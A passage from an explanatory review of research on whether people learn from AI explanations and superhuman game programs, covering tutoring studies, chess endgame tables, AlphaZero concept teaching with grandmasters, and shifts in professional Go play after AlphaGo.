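The researchers then compared 40 people who studied alone, 62 who read the automated explanations, and 42 who read short explanations written by experts. In their planned analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. This result did not support the judges' high opinion, though an experiment with groups this small could have missed a modest effect.

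Among the 56 people who had done well on the first question, those with the experts' explanations chose better tests for circuits than either of the other groups. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers chose the subgroups afterwards and sorted people by a single answer. They think the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and stuck to the main rule, while the automated ones were long and well organised. A judge that looks for depth and detail will rate the long version higher, even if a beginner can't keep it in mind.

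Language models might be more useful as stand-ins for the people being tested. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) used 14 models in place of human participants in versions of five published experiments. In one of the original experiments, people learned to estimate blood alcohol levels. They got 63.6% of new cases right if they had seen what change would have altered each answer, 61.4% if they had seen causes, and 59.0% if they had seen neither. On a similar task with invented data, the three methods came out in the same order for eight of the 14 models, which is better than chance, since a random ranking would match one time in six. But a language model can easily process a long text, so it may not struggle with an explanation that would overwhelm a person.

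### Convincing advice and useful advice

Advice can fail because people ignore it or because it does them no good. Kenny and colleagues combine the two in a measure for recommendations, such as what a refused applicant should do to get a loan:

value of advice = average of (1 if the person follows it, otherwise 0) × (benefit if she does)

Suppose 80% of players follow a popular tip that saves them half a step, and 40% follow a strange one that saves them two steps. Averaged over all players, the popular tip saves 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 steps and the strange one saves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. These figures are invented, but the kitchen experiment had the same pattern. An analyst who chose the tip that players liked or followed most would have chosen the less helpful one.

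Researchers should also measure the benefit of a rule against what people would do without it. If 70% of players already let the server cook once, a tip to do so can change the behaviour of at most 30%.

In a Japanese study that Kenny and colleagues describe, people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and rated possible ways to qualify. They were generally less willing to act on suggestions that required larger changes. An applicant may therefore be least likely to take the advice that would help her most. A bank that tests its explanations only by how convincing they are will tend to offer her easier advice instead.

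### What people have to know already

The players in the kitchen accepted the strange tip only after they saw it work. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that what people can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know. In their view, an explanation can teach someone who knows nothing about the subject what the model will predict, but not what the right answer is or when the model is wrong.

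A program calculates an explanation from the model and the case, with no further information about the right answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the model has already made the best prediction it can. On that assumption, the explanation adds no evidence about the answer, so a person can use it to correct the model only by comparing it with something she knows independently.

Suppose a system warns of cancer and explains the warning by highlighting a dark patch on a prostate scan. A doctor knows where the prostate is and that tumours often look dark, so she can dismiss the warning if the patch is in the wrong place. Someone without this knowledge sees only a highlighted patch. Baskar and colleagues describe a real example, in which a system classified an X-ray as not showing COVID-19 and listed five reasons, such as a low probability of cloudy areas in the lungs. A senior radiologist replied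 that it had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung. The radiologist could reject the explanation because it was clear and radiologists know what such areas look like.

In experiments with staged predictions, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the machine more often when they could not use their own knowledge of the subject, and also when the explanation fitted their intuitions. These results support the idea that prior knowledge affects how people use explanations, though the researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not directly test their theorems. The results also reveal a risk that people will be convinced by explanations that fit their mistaken beliefs.

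Chen and colleagues consider a person whose understanding stays fixed while she judges a single case, so their argument need not conflict with the kitchen experiment, where people learned something true that contradicted their intuitions. The kitchen players had four rounds to try the tip and see how long they took, which gave them evidence beyond the tip itself. A judge who adopts a new bail rule cannot test it this way, because she learns the results months later and never learns what the people she jailed would have done.

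### Putting experts' knowledge into words

People also cannot always explain how they make decisions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and researchers call this tacit knowledge. An expert's stated rule may therefore leave out what makes her good at her job, much as a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find what experts leave out by studying what they do.

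The task was to reply to a child who has made a mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step method. They had also collected hundreds of real conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. When Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to write down how the experts think, it produced eight steps.

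The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and split them into groups of 85 to 99, each given different guidance. Each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They subtracted the novice's score from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance for the novices | How far they scored below the experts |
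|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three-step method | 0.43 |
| Steps written by the language model without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Three steps written by the language model from the conversations | 0.46 |
| Eight steps written by the language model from the conversations | −0.09 |

With the eight steps, the novices scored slightly higher than the experts, but the difference was not statistically significant. These novices did significantly better than those who had received the experts' method.

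Most of this advantage was in caring (0.82 points), and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The second of the language model's eight steps was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group began with something like "Good try". In the experts' method, encouragement was only one of ten possible strategies under a single step. The model's instruction may therefore reflect a habit that the experts did not think worth mentioning, or it may simply be easier to follow.

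The fourth row of the table supports the second explanation. The language model had access to the same conversations, but when its advice was limited to three steps, the novices did no better than with the experts' method. None of the three steps dealt specifically with encouragement. So the form of the advice mattered, not just access to expert behaviour. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the eight-step guide was longer than the method it beat. A single step like "determine the strategy" can be harder for a beginner than "Begin by praising the effort" because it requires choosing among ten strategies.

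The scores came from a language model, GPT-4o, which is a weakness given the earlier result with the AI judges. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies, and their ratings agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o's on caring (correlation 0.79) and less closely on usefulness (0.54). But the tutors were also rating replies, and nobody measured whether the pupils would have learned more mathematics.

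### From experiments to work

These studies suggest that a rule helps when people can apply it immediately and it changes a decision that matters. An accurate description of the best strategy can fail to meet either condition, as the imitation-based tip and the three-move rule did. The preferences of people and of a language model are both poor guides to how useful a rule is.

The tasks were much easier to study than most real decisions. A computer can find the best moves in the kitchen and the island game, so the researchers knew which advice was right. They could also simulate the kitchen thousands of times to estimate the value of each action. A hospital can't do this with its patients, and would have to estimate the values from records, which leave some outcomes unseen. Bastani and colleagues suggest that an employer could instead compare ordinary workers with its best ones, but the resulting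 tips could be no better than what the best workers already do.

Most participants were beginners who spent less than an hour on a task and had little to lose. The kitchen tip also stayed on the screen while people played, so the experiment tested whether they could apply a rule, not whether they would remember it the next week. The island game was stricter in this respect, because people answered the final questions without the explanations.

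A good rule can also become a bad one when conditions change. In the kitchen game, the server should never cook while the chef is there, but should cook twice once the chef has left. The researchers told the players that the best strategy had changed. Workers may not be told, and these experiments did not measure whether people who have learned a rule notice when it no longer applies.

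## Can experts learn from game-playing systems that beat them?

The people who ran the kitchen or fought over the islands were mostly beginners, who can gain a lot from a rule that any expert already knows. Teaching something new to people who are already among the best in the world is harder. Board games are a clean test of whether a machine can do this, because computers play chess and Go far better than any person and can judge the quality of each human move.

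### A table of perfect moves

For chess endings with only a few pieces, programmers don't need a neural network. They can build an endgame table, which covers every possible position with those pieces and gives the result and the number of moves it takes. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built an early one for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's explanation of the method, which works backwards from checkmate:

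1. Generate every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all.
2. Write 0 on each position in which the queen's side has already given checkmate.
3. Write 1 on each position in which the queen's side can move to a 0.
4. Write 2 on each position in which every legal move by the rook's side leads to a numbered position.
5. Continue in the same way, alternating between the sides, until no new position gets a number.

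The numbers count single moves by either side. In general,

queen's side to move: number = 1 + lowest number it can reach

rook's side to move: number = 1 + highest number it can reach

The second formula applies only if all the defender's moves lead to numbered positions, since otherwise the defender can escape. For example, if the defender can choose between positions numbered 5, 9 and 11, the current position is numbered 12, and the best defence is to move to the position numbered 11. The highest number in Thompson's table is 61, so the queen's side never needs more than 31 moves of its own to force a win.

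Anyone can inspect this table and play perfectly by looking up every move, but it contains no strategy. In a drawn position, Thompson's program might give up its queen for the rook because the result is a draw either way, even though a human opponent might still have made a mistake.

A strategy is also hard to extract from the numbers. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, found that most winning positions have only one move that wins fastest, though usually 15 to 25 moves keep the win. The distance to the win varies erratically between similar positions. Jansen could explain some of this variation briefly, but much of it seemed to have no explanation shorter than a large part of the analysis. Some common rules of thumb help only at certain distances from the win. Giving check, for instance, is more often the best move when the win is close.

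### Grandmasters against the table

Before Thompson's table, chess players thought this ending was easy. The grandmaster Ludek Pachman wrote in a 1977 book that it was simple to win for anyone who knew the method. That year, according to Jansen, Thompson challenged Walter Browne, who won the US championship several times, to play the queen's side against the table. Browne started from a position that takes 31 moves to win and had 50 moves to do it, as in tournament chess.

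Browne stopped after 45 moves, still at least nine moves from the win. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried almost the same position again, rotated on the board, and won in exactly 50 moves.

Jansen used the table to count Browne's mistakes, meaning moves that delayed the win. Browne made 12 in each game, which added 23 moves to the first and 19 to the second. The second game therefore took 31 + 19 = 50 moves, while the first would have taken at least 31 + 23 = 54. Jansen doubts that Browne had made much real progress. The two games were similar for the first 31 moves, and Browne was perhaps a little lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

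Other masters also failed. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) quotes Michie's description of their frustration. He recalled that the computer defended in ways that seemed bizarre to them, such as moving the rook away from its king. When they asked about its strategy, the only answer was "It's in the table." Michie imagined a similar system running a factory or a transport network. If it did something equally strange, its supervisors would not know whether it had found a clever solution or broken down.

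The masters' usual method for winning the ending was good enough against people. Jansen examined 24games in which masters had played the ending against each other. The players with the rook made errors about as large as those of the players with the queen, so the wins took roughly as long as they would have with perfect play on both sides. Against the table, masters faced a kind of defence that they had never had to overcome. A model can fail in a similar way on cases that differ from its training data.

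Studying the ending in books helped little. One of Jansen's subjects, an international master (the title below grandmaster), read about it halfway through a series of test games. The share of mistaken moves fell from 48% to 40%, and the average loss fell from 1.08 to 0.91 moves per turn. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

One player apparently did find a strategy. Friedel recalls that the future grandmaster Peter Leko, then a 14-year-old guest, failed against the computer one evening. Leko worked out a method in his head while lying in bed and played flawlessly the next morning. If the story is accurate, the ending has a policy that at least one very talented person could remember and apply. But Friedel doesn't describe the method, so other players can't learn it from the story.

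Programmers have since completed the tables for endings with five, six and seven pieces. Friedel says that these tables cover about five hundred trillion positions, and that the play of programs that use them is completely incomprehensible.

### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

Unlike a table, a neural network might have internal concepts that a researcher could look for, because it has to choose moves in positions it was not trained on. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

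In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that chess players might not know. They started from positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that explains the difference is likely one the program learned late in training.

They represented each idea, or concept, as a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer of the network. A position's score for the concept is

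score = v₁·z₁ + v₂·z₂ + v₃·z₃ + …

where each z is the activity of a unit and each v is its weight. For each starting position, the researchers took the line of play AlphaZero preferred and several that it had considered and rejected. They then had a computer find weights that ranked the preferred line above the rejected ones at every step. For some concepts they reversed the ranking, since a plan may also aim to avoid something.

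Suppose a layer has three units (the main layer the researchers studied has 16,384). Their activity is 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they rank the two lines correctly. Many other weights do too, and the computer looks for those with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most weights at zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. The problem is also convex, so the computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than nearby ones.

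The researchers tested the method on strategic themes that people had already labelled. In one layer of AlphaZero's network, the resulting concepts ranked about 92% of new comparisons correctly. When the researchers strengthened a theme in the network's activity, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the network was using the information and not just storing it.

Most of the new concepts were useless for teaching, and the researchers used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether another program could learn a concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

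The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

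"Novel" has a narrow meaning here because the filter only compares the activity that two collections of games produce in AlphaZero's network. It doesn't measure what grandmasters know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in human games.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues taught the remaining concepts to four of the world's leading players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player was given three or four concepts and first tried to find the best move in four positions for each. The players then saw AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, with some of its calculations. Finally, they worked on new positions illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

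The researchers published percentages without saying which player was which. The number of positions in each test gives the counts.

| Grandmaster | Positions in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the second set of positions may have been easier, and no control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves for these concepts. After a dozen surprising solutions, the players may also have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one, without understanding any particular concept. The researchers controlled for this kind of general learning when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people. They could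 have done so by having a second group of grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The players' comments give some evidence that they understood what they were taught. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had originally wanted to put it. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster correctly explained why provoking the pawn move helped. For this concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

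The lesson failed with another concept, in which AlphaZero stayed behind in material in return for more space and more active pieces. A grandmaster chose the right move in one such position before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar position because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, which limit the ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero is not limited by such principles, can calculate far more, and has no need to finish a game quickly. A person with limited time and energy may do better with a slightly weaker move that leaves fewer chances to go wrong, so AlphaZero's move is not always the best one for a human.

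The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody turned the concepts into rules. The researchers worked out how the new concepts relate to familiar ones, such as space and king safety, but a player can't use a list of related ideas to decide when to sacrifice a queen. Even if the grandmasters learned something real, they could not simply pass it on to a weaker player, who may need many more examples or may never see what the examples have in common.

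### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, and professionals at first took the move for an operator's mistake. David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, explains in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn to make this type of move only on the third or fourth line.

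*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to rate each move and found that the quality of human decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory. They attribute the improvement to new ideas that spread from machines to people and led people to further ideas of their own.

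This dataset is so large that the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke, but comparing periods cannot by itself show what caused it. Professionals might have been improving for other reasons, and computers had been getting better at Go for years before 2016.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied the style of professional games from 1980 to 2026 rather than their quality. They measured what they call strategic tension, the degree to which the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another. They had a Go program predict who would end up with each point on the board, then added a stone in a random place and noted how the predictions changed, repeating this many times. Groups of stones and disputed areas were strongly linked if their predicted outcomes changed together, though the strength of the link also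 depended on factors such as how close they were.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which measures how strongly a disturbance can spread through the network. If two groups share a link of strength w and nothing else is connected, the tension is w; if three groups are all linked to one another with strength w, it is 2w. A board with several connected fights therefore has higher tension than one with the same number of separate fights.

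In professional games, average tension stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo therefore can't have started the change. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began soon after an earlier generation of Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, had made progress. But the study shows only that the timing matched, and it has no data on which players used these programs.

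Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have the highest tension of any human games, because beginners start many local fights that they can't settle, and tension falls steadily as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues use this as evidence that the rise among professionals reflects a new style, since improvement in the old style should have lowered tension. In balanced positions, humans make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but they still handle them less well than the programs.

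### Understanding or copying?

A professional who plays a machine's move may understand why it works or may have memorised it. Move ratings can't distinguish the two, because a copied move gets the same high rating as one the player worked out. A move that has never appeared in a human game isn't conclusive evidence of understanding either, because the player may have learned it from a computer at home.

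Both kinds of learning probably occur. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study the program's sequences and play them in top competitions. A player can memorise a sequence without understanding it, but will get into difficulty when the opponent departs from it.

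The rise in tension is harder to explain by memory alone, because Cerioli and colleagues summed it over the first 200 moves, and mid-game fights rarely repeat exactly. They also checked whether professionals had just picked up simple habits, such as playing further from the previous move. Recent professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than earlier ones did, and more often in contact with enemy stones, so changes in these habits are unlikely to account for the rise. This is indirect evidence of learning, and the researchers warn that people who study with AI may passively copy its moves and stop thinking for themselves.

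A better test would give players new positions in which the familiar machine move is sometimes wrong. This would distinguish players who understand the move, and so notice what has changed, from those who have memorised it and play it anyway. The new positions in the AlphaZero study came closer to this than the Go records do, but the researchers chose only positions where the concept applied.

Copying can also make play more uniform. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that links the use of AI in board games to better and more original moves but also to convergence on fewer patterns. Professional openings in Go changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Players can adopt original moves while play as a whole becomes more uniform. If ten players each give up a different favourite opening for the same new one, all ten are playing something new, but the number of openings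 has fallen from ten to one.

If everybody in a tournament plays the same opening, opponents can prepare for it. Players who all learn from the same program may also share its mistakes. Schut and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues showing that small, deliberate changes to a position can cause even programs like AlphaZero to make mistakes. A player who had only copied such a program would have no way to notice these mistakes.
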